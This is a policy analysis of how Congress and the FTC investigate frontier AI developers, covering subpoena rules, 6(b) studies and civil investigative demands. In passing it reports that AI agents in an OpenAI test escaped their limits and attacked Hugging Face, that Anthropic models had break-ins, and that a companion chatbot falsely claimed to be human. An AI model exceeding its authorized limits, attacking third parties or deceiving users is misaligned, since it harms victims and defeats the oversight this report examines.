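It is hard to tell how much the letters achieved. OpenAI published its long report two days after the Democrats' deadline, so the letters may have had some effect. But the company was also facing pressure from customers, reporters and state officials, and would probably have published something anyway.

Democratic senators had no more power than their House colleagues. In the last week of July, Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (2026). A private meeting can be informative, but the executive decides what to bring up. On September 9 the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI another list of questions, due on September 24. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was concerned that the company was changing its models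 in ways that would make future investigations like METR's harder.

### What the majority did instead

Republican committee chairs could subpoena both companies, but they also preferred to ask. In a November 2025 letter, Garbarino (2025), the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the committee's staff a classified briefing on their new models' hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement", and OpenAI said it had held several others with House and Senate committees that week.

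Classified briefings let companies discuss weaknesses that they could not safely describe in public, but they leave no public record for checking what the companies say later. Three months after the April briefings, the committee had to ask OpenAI what had gone wrong in its testing.

On July 31, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, sent a joint letter. It requested a briefing but no documents, and it set no deadline (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Ten days later Ramirez signed Casar's letters to the companies and helped lead the one to Johnson, so she apparently did not think a briefing would be enough.

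The majority's toughest demand came from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a homeland security subcommittee. On September 10 he opened an investigation of OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported that he gave the company 16 questions and until October 1 to answer them. On the same day Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, urged OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. In public, OpenAI answered Hawley much as it had answered Casar, even though Hawley chairs a subcommittee. Its spokesperson responded to both senators by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

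A hearing followed on September 30, but it was in the Senate and Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, gave the most detailed account of the incident. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Casar's September 2 letter had already included the last two figures. METR could explain what the agents had done, but only OpenAI's executives could have explained what they had known and why they let the testing continue.

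Under the usual Senate rule, Hawley would have needed either a committee vote or the agreement of the senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, to subpoena Altman. Kim might well have agreed, since he worried at the hearing that companies might never report many such incidents. So a lack of legal power doesn't fully explain why Congress failed to get sworn answers from OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general did subpoena the company.

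### Why the minority cannot issue a subpoena

Each chamber holds the power to subpoena and delegates it to its committees, which the majority controls. Minority members have no subpoena power, regardless of seniority, even when 29 of them act together.

Minority members can propose a subpoena at a committee meeting and hope that some of the majority will join them. In February 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee tried to subpoena Elon Musk, and Republicans blocked them by 20 votes to 19. That July, in one of the committee's subcommittees, Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat who later signed all three August letters, proposed a subpoena for the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Three Republicans voted with the Democrats, and the motion passed 8–2. This tactic works only when an issue divides the majority, and a chair who expects to lose a vote can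 avoid holding a meeting.

Minority members also have a right to call their own witnesses when a committee holds a hearing. They can't use this right to start a hearing, and their witnesses may decline to come.

A 1928 law gives the minority more power to obtain the government's own records. Under section 2954 of Title 5, known as the "rule of seven", any seven members of the House Oversight Committee can request information from an executive agency on a subject within the committee's jurisdiction, and the agency must supply it. Five members of the Senate's homeland security committee can do the same. Casar, who sits on the Oversight Committee, would have needed only six other members to make such a request.

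The law does not apply to private companies, so Casar could not have used it to demand OpenAI's logs. He could have asked an agency for whatever OpenAI had given it, but OpenAI's reply named no agency that had received anything. It is also uncertain whether a court would enforce such a request. Democrats sued in 2017 for records about the Trump hotel in Washington, and an appeals court ruled in 2020 that they had the right to bring the case. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but the Democrats dropped the suit in 2023 and the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling.

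### The midterm elections and what Democrats have promised

The Democrats who wrote in August will be in the majority when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Their party won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is set to become Speaker, and Senate Democrats have reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader.

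Jordan, Comer, Garbarino and Hawley will lose their chairs. Ramirez, now the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, would ordinarily be in line to lead it. She or another chair could reissue the August questions as subpoenas almost word for word, but 146 days will have passed by then. The letters did not themselves require either company to preserve its logs in the meantime.

If a company refuses to comply, House Democrats could lose 41 of their own votes and still have the 218 that guarantee a majority for contempt. But President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring a criminal case.

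Democrats have promised many investigations. On election night, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about the forests they would need for "all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) lists the Epstein files, Musk, the Iran war and Trump's business interests as likely subjects. Because Trump can veto their bills, Democrats can expect to pass few major laws, which leaves more time for hearings.

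*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies. The tracker has a category for AI companies, but its entries from late November are mostly about Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI developers use. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department, which approves its exports to China. Kim wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify under oath.

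Democrats cannot issue a subpoena on any of these promises before January 3. Most House committees will then have to meet and adopt rules before their chairs can sign subpoenas alone. It also isn't settled which committee would investigate AI developers. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

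The law firm WilmerHale predicts in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that the new majorities will examine how frontier developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom, and advises companies to review their document retention practices before January. WilmerHale earns fees from companies under investigation, so it benefits when they are worried, but its forecast fits what Democrats have been asking since August.

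### Do investigations increase under divided government?

From January the United States will have divided government, in which the President's party does not control all of Congress. Many people assume that this leads to more investigations, but the political scientist David Mayhew found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that it made little difference to the number of heavily publicized investigations of alleged misconduct in the executive branch. He counted those between 1946 and 1990 that reached the front page of The New York Times on at least 20 days.

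Later researchers used broader data and mostly disagreed with Mayhew. *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), by David Parker and Matthew Dull, examined committee investigations of alleged waste, fraud and abuse in the executive branch from 1947 to 2004. It found that divided government produced more investigations and more intensive ones, although the effect depended on the period and on which parties were involved. Mayhew had left out most of these investigations because he counted only those that got at least 20 days of front-page coverage.

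The largest study, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's *Investigating the President* (2016), analyzed nearly 13,000 days of hearings between 1898 and 2014. It found that the House investigated the executive considerably more under divided government, especially when the parties were far apart. It found no such clear pattern in the Senate, where the minority has more influence over committees. This suggests the change in January will matter most in the House.

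Kriner and Schickler also measured a political incentive for a majority to investigate the President. In a 2014 article covering 1953 to 2006, they estimated that 20 additional days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the President's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. That is a substantial effect, though 20 days of hearings in one month is a lot. They had to rule out that committees investigate Presidents who are already in trouble, and they supported their estimate with survey experiments. The evidence on divided government has a similar weakness. Even a century of data includes fewer than 60 Congresses, and party control changed in only some of them.

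All this research concerns investigations of the executive branch, and the incentive it identifies doesn't fully apply to investigations of companies. A majority that shares the President's party has reason to avoid embarrassing him, so it may investigate businesses instead. Before the last Congress began, the law firm Akin's *Congressional Investigations Outlook for the 119th Congress & the Trump Administration* told clients to expect inquiries "mainly outside of the federal government" once Republicans held the White House and both chambers. Reed Smith's *Congressional oversight is becoming a boardroom issue* later reported that committees had widened their focus to companies, universities and nonprofits.

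Bloomberg Law's *New Congress Expected to Zoom to Private Sector Investigations* predicted a focus on the private sector and a look back at the Biden administration. Jordan's investigations fit both predictions. He subpoenaed OpenAI, nine other technology companies and eight health insurers, and his March 2025 letters to AI companies were largely about the Biden administration. He was using companies' records to investigate a government that his party opposed.

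Democrats could do the same in 2027. A committee that wants to know how the Trump administration treats AI companies can demand the companies' side of the correspondence, which may be easier to get than the administration's own. Developers with close ties to the White House would be the most exposed. But such an investigation would mainly yield emails about contracts, donations and export licenses, and the public might learn nothing more about escaped agents.

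Nobody seems to have counted congressional demands on companies for long enough to show whether divided government increases them. The count would be difficult because committees do not have to publish their subpoenas, and letters like Casar's would have to be counted separately. For now, the safest forecast is probably in *No Matter Who Wins*, in which the law firm Wiley told technology companies to expect scrutiny from either party. Nvidia's Huang, for example, sat for a closed-door interview with House members on December 1, while Republicans still held the majority and despite Trump's support for him. Control of Congress may affect which questions companies are asked more than how many.

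### Should the minority have its own subpoenas?

The main argument for giving the minority subpoena power is that majorities tend to protect their allies. If the President favors an industry and his party controls Congress, the members with the strongest reason to ask that industry difficult questions cannot compel answers. Casar's questions about past incidents were specific, and Congress could have used the answers to write laws. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer them and faced no legal penalty.

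A legislature can function with such a power, as Germany's does. Under the German constitution, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A quarter of that committee can then insist on hearing particular evidence, and if the majority refuses, a judge decides. An opposition with a quarter of the seats can therefore investigate the government without the majority's support.

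Critics could reply that this would multiply partisan demands. Jordan's Democratic counterpart could have answered each of his subpoenas with another. Companies would have to search for documents twice, perhaps for opposite reasons, and *Eastland* would still prevent most of them from suing to block the subpoenas. More people in Congress would also handle sensitive security records, which either side could publish.

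A minority subpoena would also be hard to enforce, because a majority that opposed it would be unlikely to vote for contempt. Unless Congress also let the minority go to court, the subpoena would have little more force than a letter. The long dispute over the rule of seven suggests that litigation would be slow.

A narrow version seems worth trying, in which a quarter of a committee could demand documents, but not testimony, about a specified safety incident. A judge could hear objections, and rules could keep security details confidential. This would have covered Casar's request for a count of past incidents and excluded most broad, politically motivated demands. It would be less necessary if Congress created a standing duty to report incidents, which would apply whichever party held the majority. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and several colleagues introduced in July,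 would require reports of critical safety incidents, according to CFO Dive.

The House can change its subpoena rules by a simple majority when it adopts its rules in January. A minority subpoena power would have helped Democrats in August, but in January it would help Jordan.

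## The Federal Trade Commission's studies of AI partnerships and companion chatbots

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI, to describe under oath how they test and monitor the chatbots that people use as companions. It used Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it had used the same section to study OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with the cloud companies that invest in them. The 2024 study began under a Democratic chair and the 2025 study under a Republican one, which is some evidence that the FTC will keep using this tool when the party in control changes.

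### How a 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets the FTC require "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's business, conduct, practices and management. The salt producers in *Morton Salt* challenged an order under this section and lost, so a developer resisting one faces an unfavorable precedent.

A study begins when the commissioners vote for a resolution that sets its subject. The FTC then sends an order to each company. Under the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the standard text for the chatbot study, a company must tell the FTC's staff within 14 days which questions it cannot fully answer and who has the missing information. It can ask the staff to narrow the questions. It has 45 days to file its report, and a company official must swear to the contents. If the company withholds documents as privileged, it must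 list them in enough detail for the staff to judge whether the claim is valid.

A company that misses the deadline can receive a notice of default, and 30 days later a daily penalty begins. Congress set the penalty at $100 in 1914. It is now $698, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). A year of penalties would total about $255,000, which is very little for OpenAI. By comparison, a company that violates a final FTC order against unfair or deceptive practices can owe $53,088 per violation. The more serious threat is that a court will order the company to answer and hold it in contempt if it still refuses. Anyone who willfully makes a false statement in a required report can also face up to three years in prison.

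The FTC can publish what it learns when this serves the public interest, but Section 6(f) forbids it to reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information, according to the text on the government site govinfo. The FTC therefore reports such material in aggregate or without names. If a company has marked an answer "confidential", the FTC must normally give it ten days' notice before disclosing the answer. The FTC can still share answers with federal and state law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, and the confidentiality rules do not stop it from giving them to a committee of Congress.

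The staff then write a report, and the commissioners vote on whether to release it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the whole process often takes years.

### Why the FTC usually asks fewer than ten companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act slows large studies. An agency that wants to ask ten or more entities the same questions within twelve months needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, as the FTC (2016) explained in a notice about a planned study of e-cigarettes. The agency must also publish its plan and invite comments, which can add months. The FTC accepted the delay for the e-cigarette study because the industry ranged from tobacco companies to small operators with one location. It had done the same for a study of food marketing to children, according to the FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment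 Request* (2010).

Most of the FTC's studies of technology companies stay below the threshold. In December 2020 it sent orders to nine social media and video companies. It sent five orders in the AI partnerships study and seven in the chatbot study, including one each to Meta and its subsidiary Instagram.

The threshold matters less for frontier AI than for most industries because there are few frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would add only five companies to the count. A study of the Hugging Face break-in would also need answers from outside testers and the victims. But the Act counts companies together only if they receive identical questions, so the staff could probably write separate questions for these groups. A survey of the hundreds of businesses that run AI agents would need the White House's approval.

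### The 2024 study of AI partnerships

By late 2023, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had committed billions of dollars to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported totals of $13.75 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon to Anthropic and $2.55 billion from Google to Anthropic. The public knew little about what the investors received in return. On January 25, 2024, under its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, the FTC announced orders to all five companies.

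In its orders, the FTC asked the companies for the agreements and the documents explaining their purpose. It also asked about the deals' practical implications, including for decisions about new products and rights of oversight, and about their effects on competition and the market for inputs such as computing power. Finally, it asked what the companies had told other governments about these subjects, at a time when British, French and EU authorities were looking into some of the same deals. A similar question about AI incidents would be useful because the FTC would learn what a developer had reported to the European Commission.

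The companies supplied information until September 2024, and the FTC published the staff's report on January 17, 2025. That was 358 days after it announced the orders, which is fast for a 6(b) study. The staff had limited the study to five narrow questions because they expected the deals to change quickly, and Amazon did invest another $4 billion in Anthropic before the report came out.

The staff found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity in the developers and certain rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Some also had rights to be consulted or to receive exclusive treatment. In return, the developers got discounted computing power, but they had to spend a large portion of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it may reduce how much the investor could lose.

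The cloud companies could also obtain a lot of information about the developers, including their finances and how well their models performed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build AI models too, and the staff warned that they might use this information to compete with their partners. The staff also warned that the deals could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers, and could affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled engineers.

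The report was useful but had little to do with safety. None of the questions concerned dangerous capabilities or security, although the one about oversight rights might have shown whether an investor could influence the release of a model. The staff stressed that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Their summary lists contract terms that apply "to varying degrees" without matching them to companies.

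All five commissioners voted to release the report. In the FTC's announcement, Khan said such deals could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, each wrote a partial dissent. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work". But he objected to the chapter on possible effects on competition, arguing that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He advised people to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He was right that the evidence was narrow, though the staff had already acknowledged this. Three days after the report's release, Trump took office and made Ferguson chair.

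### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

The FTC under Ferguson opened its own AI study less than eight months after he became chair. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. According to its announcement, the agency was particularly interested in how chatbots affect children and what companies do to limit the harm.

The companion chatbot order is far longer than the partnerships order, with 23 requests, many of them in several parts. Companies must break down their revenue from each product by month and age group, and list their 100 most popular chatbot characters. They must explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, including with minors, and hand over documents about concerns raised by employees. Most of the requests cover the period from January 2022 until the company has fully complied.

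The three commissioners, all Republicans because Trump had fired the Democrats, approved the study 3–0. Ferguson called protecting children "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC", alongside "fostering innovation". Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, described reports that companies had released companion chatbots despite warnings from their own staff. She had encouraged such a study since at least that spring and presented it as consistent with President Trump's plan for American dominance in AI. The third commissioner, Mark Meador, wrote in his own statement that the FTC should act if later investigations found legal violations.

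The FTC has not published its findings. It gave no completion date at the start, as Lennett noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report sometime in 2027. He said that 6(b) studies usually take about five years and that he had chosen the companies selectively to avoid a long delay. He also said that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving. This was about eight months after the 45-day deadline, which was evidently flexible. By early December 2026, the study had been running for almost 15 months, longer than the whole partnerships study.

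The delay makes the study less useful to legislators, whom Ferguson hoped it would help. By June, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had enacted rules on how chatbots interact with minors. Families had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases. Some of the state laws may contain mistakes that the FTC's data would have revealed. But a hasty report on seven companies' answers might have been no better than the chapter Ferguson had criticized.

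The FTC's choice of questions will also limit what it can learn. In February 2026, Senators Scott, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat, urged it to examine how AI companions affect older adults (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026). They described a man who had retired early after a stroke and whose AI companion sent him messages insisting that it was a real person and giving a fake address where they could meet. The order asks for figures by age group but puts everyone aged 25 or over in a single group. The FTC would need more data from the companies to find out whether people in their seventies are at greater risk than people in their thirties.

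### What a study of safety testing could ask

The chatbot order already covers safety testing. A company that built the model behind its chatbot must describe how it trained, tested and red-teamed that model, the standards it set for release, the safeguards it considered, and why it rejected any of them. It must also give the job title of whoever approved each release. Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all build their own models, so four frontier developers have had to answer these questions.

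Their answers may extend well beyond children's safety. The order defines a companion product as a program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by giving emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. ChatGPT arguably fits this description. The question about red-teaming, read literally, would then cover tests of whether the model behind ChatGPT can help with hacking. The staff may have agreed to a narrower answer, since they are studying companionship.

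The order would not have revealed much about the Hugging Face incident. It covers products that people in the United States use, or that a company is developing for them, and most of the intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. To study such incidents, the FTC would have to write a new order that covered models in internal use. The FTC could ask each developer to state under oath how many times a model had exceeded its authorized limits in the past year, a question that OpenAI and Anthropic left unanswered in August 2026. It could also ask when company leaders learned of each case and what employees had warned about beforehand.

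Section 6(b) allows the FTC to require annual reports as well as special ones, and its tobacco studies have gone on for decades. The commissioners could therefore require frontier developers to report on their safety testing every year without a new law from Congress, though the FTC has not tried this with AI.

The main legal limit is that, under *Morton Salt*, an agency's inquiry must be within its authority, and the FTC's job is to protect consumers and competition. The FTC can easily justify asking whether a developer's public claims about safety are true, or whether poor security puts customers' data at risk. It would have a weaker case for asking whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether foreign spies could steal its weights. A developer would have its best chance of resisting these questions, but a court might still allow them because the FTC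 can investigate the "conduct, practices, and management" of almost any business that affects commerce (FTC, 2025). The FTC would also have trouble getting answers about classified military work.

The FTC's limited remit matters more once it has the answers. If the FTC learned from a study that a developer had tested a dangerous model carelessly, it could recommend legislation, share the answers with another agency, or sue if it found an unfair or deceptive practice. But it has no general power to delay a model's release to protect national security or public safety.

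Outsiders might not learn which developer was careless. With only five companies in a study, even an anonymous account of an unusual incident could identify the company, so FTC staff might have to leave out the most interesting details. Developers would probably argue that their test results are confidential commercial information. The FTC could still publish totals, such as the number of serious incidents across the industry, which would be more than the public has now.

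A 6(b) study is also a poor way to investigate a particular company that may have broken the law. The FTC instead used civil investigative demands for the 2026 safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### Who decides what the FTC studies

The President nominates the FTC's five commissioners, the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms, and the President chooses one of them as chair. The commissioners must vote to send 6(b) orders, but the chair directs the staff who draft the orders and analyze the answers, so a study is unlikely to go ahead without the chair's support. Other commissioners can push for a study of a particular subject, as Holyoak did with chatbots.

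Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* notes that no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the law does not require the President to fill the other two seats. The FTC can also keep working with empty seats. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (govinfo, 2020), a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining commissioners" to use all of the agency's powers. The two remaining Republicans could therefore still have issued new orders after Holyoak left in late 2025.

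Until 2025, the main protection for commissioners was a rule that the President could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Trump returned to office, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. Khan resigned a few weeks after he replaced her as chair, which left the parties tied. In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them their continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

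Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired an FTC commissioner over policy differences. The Court reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power. For example, it held that the agency was helping the legislature when it investigated a subject and reported on it to Congress.

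On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's statement that "the executive Power" belongs to one President. He argued that the President, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws, can answer for their work only if he can remove them. Roberts found support in the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the new departments and concluded that the President could.

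Roberts thought the FTC obviously exercises executive power, since it makes binding rules for businesses, decides cases against them and sues them in federal court. The three liberal justices dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they argued that the historical evidence was much more mixed and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. They also asked why the Federal Reserve should be treated differently, since the Court protected Federal Reserve governors from at-will dismissal on the same day.

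The ruling left the President free to fire any commissioner who votes for a study he dislikes, though it did not change Section 6(b) itself. It also weakened a safeguard in the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets the commissioners of an independent agency override the White House budget office if it refuses to approve a large survey. The President can now dismiss commissioners who do so.

Congress might be able to move the power to conduct studies to an agency whose members the President cannot fire at will, if that agency only gathered information for Congress. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and he cited an earlier case that distinguished "investigative and informative" powers from the power to sue. But he also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a law against private parties. Forcing OpenAI to file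 a report could count as exercising executive power, so it is unclear whether such an agency could compel anyone to answer.

Changing the FTC's voting rules would be a simpler reform. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. If 6(b) orders needed four votes, for example, at least one would have to come from outside the President's party. But this would make it harder to start a study as well as harder to control one. A President could also veto the bill changing the rules or, if it became law, block all 6(b) orders by leaving seats empty.

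### Does a 6(b) study survive a change of party?

The two AI studies suggest that both parties value the tool. Khan used it to examine large technology companies' influence over AI. Ferguson voted to publish the results even though he disagreed with part of them, and then used the tool himself. No commissioner voted against publishing the first study or opening the second.

An older study is better evidence because control of the FTC changed before it finished. In February 2020, under the Republican chair Joseph Simons, the agency began to examine small acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had not been required to report. The commissioners voted 5–0 to publish the findings in September 2021, when Khan was chair. The study of nine social media and video companies also began under Simons, and its report came out under Khan in 2024. A House subpoena issued at the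 start of either study would have lapsed before the findings were published.

But the commissioners in those years did not have to worry that the President would fire them for a vote. Ferguson's FTC has also followed the administration's AI policy closely. In December 2025 it set aside a Biden-era order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews, saying that the original complaint unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had opposed that order from the start, so he may have been acting on his own views. It is hard to tell whether a commissioner is being loyal to the President or agrees with him, and after *Slaughter* a President has little reason to keep a commissioner who does neither.

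Both AI studies also covered subjects that members of both parties wanted investigated. Many Republicans distrust large technology companies as much as Democrats do, and few politicians of any party want to defend chatbots that have sexual conversations with children. No President has yet faced a 6(b) study of AI that he wanted to stop. A study of whether frontier developers test their models properly could be the first if it threatened companies that the White House regards as essential to competition with China.

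A President could stop such a study without revoking the orders if the chair gave the staff other work or the commissioners declined to release the report. The companies' sworn answers would remain in the FTC's files, where a later chair could use them. A congressional committee could also request them, and the Democrats who will run those committees from January 2027 could request the chatbot answers before Ferguson publishes anything. The FTC would have to notify the companies, but it could not refuse a committee's request merely because the companies had marked their answers confidential.

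## The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (CIDs) about their safety incidents. A court can enforce CIDs, unlike Casar's August letters. But the FTC was acting as a consumer-protection agency, and most of the models behind the incidents had never been sold to consumers.

### What the FTC demanded

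News of the investigation came out on September 30, two weeks before the demands, when *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that an FTC official had confirmed it. The investigation also covers METR, the research organization that studied the Hugging Face intrusion. It began in the summer, according to CBS News, and before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to Capelouto and Gold, so the Hugging Face intrusion was probably not the original reason for it.

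*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the next day that each demand is more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi's source said that the agency would later send demands to other AI organizations and planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

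The demands for testimony followed on October 26. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic executives had received them, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received them, but gave no details. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

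Testimony could show what OpenAI's leaders had known, which is the largest gap in what Congress learned. In an FTC investigation, a witness testifies under oath in a closed, transcribed session with a lawyer present. The witness can refuse to answer only on legal grounds, such as attorney-client privilege or the right against self-incrimination.

### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 57b-1 of Title 15 of the US Code lets the FTC issue a CID when it has reason to believe that the recipient has material relevant to a possible violation. The agency does not need evidence that the recipient broke the law, so it can send a CID to an outside tester such as METR. The CID must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law it may have violated.

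A commissioner must sign each civil investigative demand (CID), acting under a resolution that the Commission has approved. In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a ten-year resolution covering products and services that use AI. If the FTC relied on that resolution in October, it needed only one commissioner's signature.

A company that objects must first discuss its objections with the FTC's staff. It can then petition the commissioners to quash or limit the demand, within 20 days of receiving it or before the deadline for answering, whichever comes first. The company does not have to hand over the disputed material while the petition is pending. But the agency that sent the demand also decides the petition, and it normally publishes petitions, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason not to file. For demands that arrived on October 14, the 20 days ended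 on November 3, unless the staff granted more time. Neither company appears to have filed a petition.

If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and the court applies the lenient tests from *Morton Salt*. Most recipients negotiate instead, which can be burdensome. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten working sessions, but FTC staff still wanted more, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

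The public cannot obtain a company's answers through a freedom-of-information request, but the FTC can use them in court. It can also share them with law enforcement agencies and congressional committees, as it can with 6(b) answers.

### How it differs from a 6(b) study

The FTC said it opened its 2024 study of AI partnerships to "build a better internal understanding" of the deals. It uses a civil investigative demand (CID) to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit.

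| | 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To study a market or practice | To investigate a possible violation |
| What the company provides | A sworn report, often with documents | Documents, written answers, physical evidence or testimony |
| White House approval | Needed for identical questions to ten or more companies | Not needed when investigating particular companies |
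| If the company refuses | A daily penalty after notice, or a court order | A court order, then contempt |
| Usual outcome | A staff report | A lawsuit, a settlement or a closed file |

A CID is usually the quicker way to get evidence about a particular incident, because the staff can question witnesses as soon as they find something in the documents to ask about. But it is a less reliable way to inform the public. The partnerships study led to a published report in less than a year, while the investigation in which the FTC sent OpenAI an earlier CID in 2023 has apparently led to neither a lawsuit nor a public account of what the agency learned.

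If an investigation ends in a lawsuit or settlement, the public may learn more than it would from a study. The FTC's complaint names the company and describes what it allegedly did wrong, which a study's report often cannot do.

A settlement could also create an ongoing duty to report. The FTC's settlements over poor data security often last 20 years and require regular assessments by an outside expert. A similar order could require outside checks of a developer's test environments long after the current commissioners have left. But later commissioners can undo an order, as Ferguson's FTC did with the one against Rytr.

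### What consumer protection law can reach

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies promised with what they did. The 2023 CID to OpenAI similarly asked for the company's advertisements, its public statements about its products' limitations and risks, and any research into how well consumers understood them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*.

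Suppose a developer tells business customers that it always tests dangerous models in isolation from the internet. To check this, the FTC could demand the developer's test logs, including logs from models the developer never intended to sell. If the claim was false, the agency would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A company choosing software to summarize its invoices, for example, might not care how the developer tests its hacking models.

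The FTC would have more trouble if the developer had made no such promise. Silence can be deceptive, but usually only when it makes another of the company's statements misleading. Anthropic made a false statement about internet access before its three break-ins, but to its models, not its customers. Relying on developers' promises also has a perverse effect, because a developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more to test than one that promises nothing.

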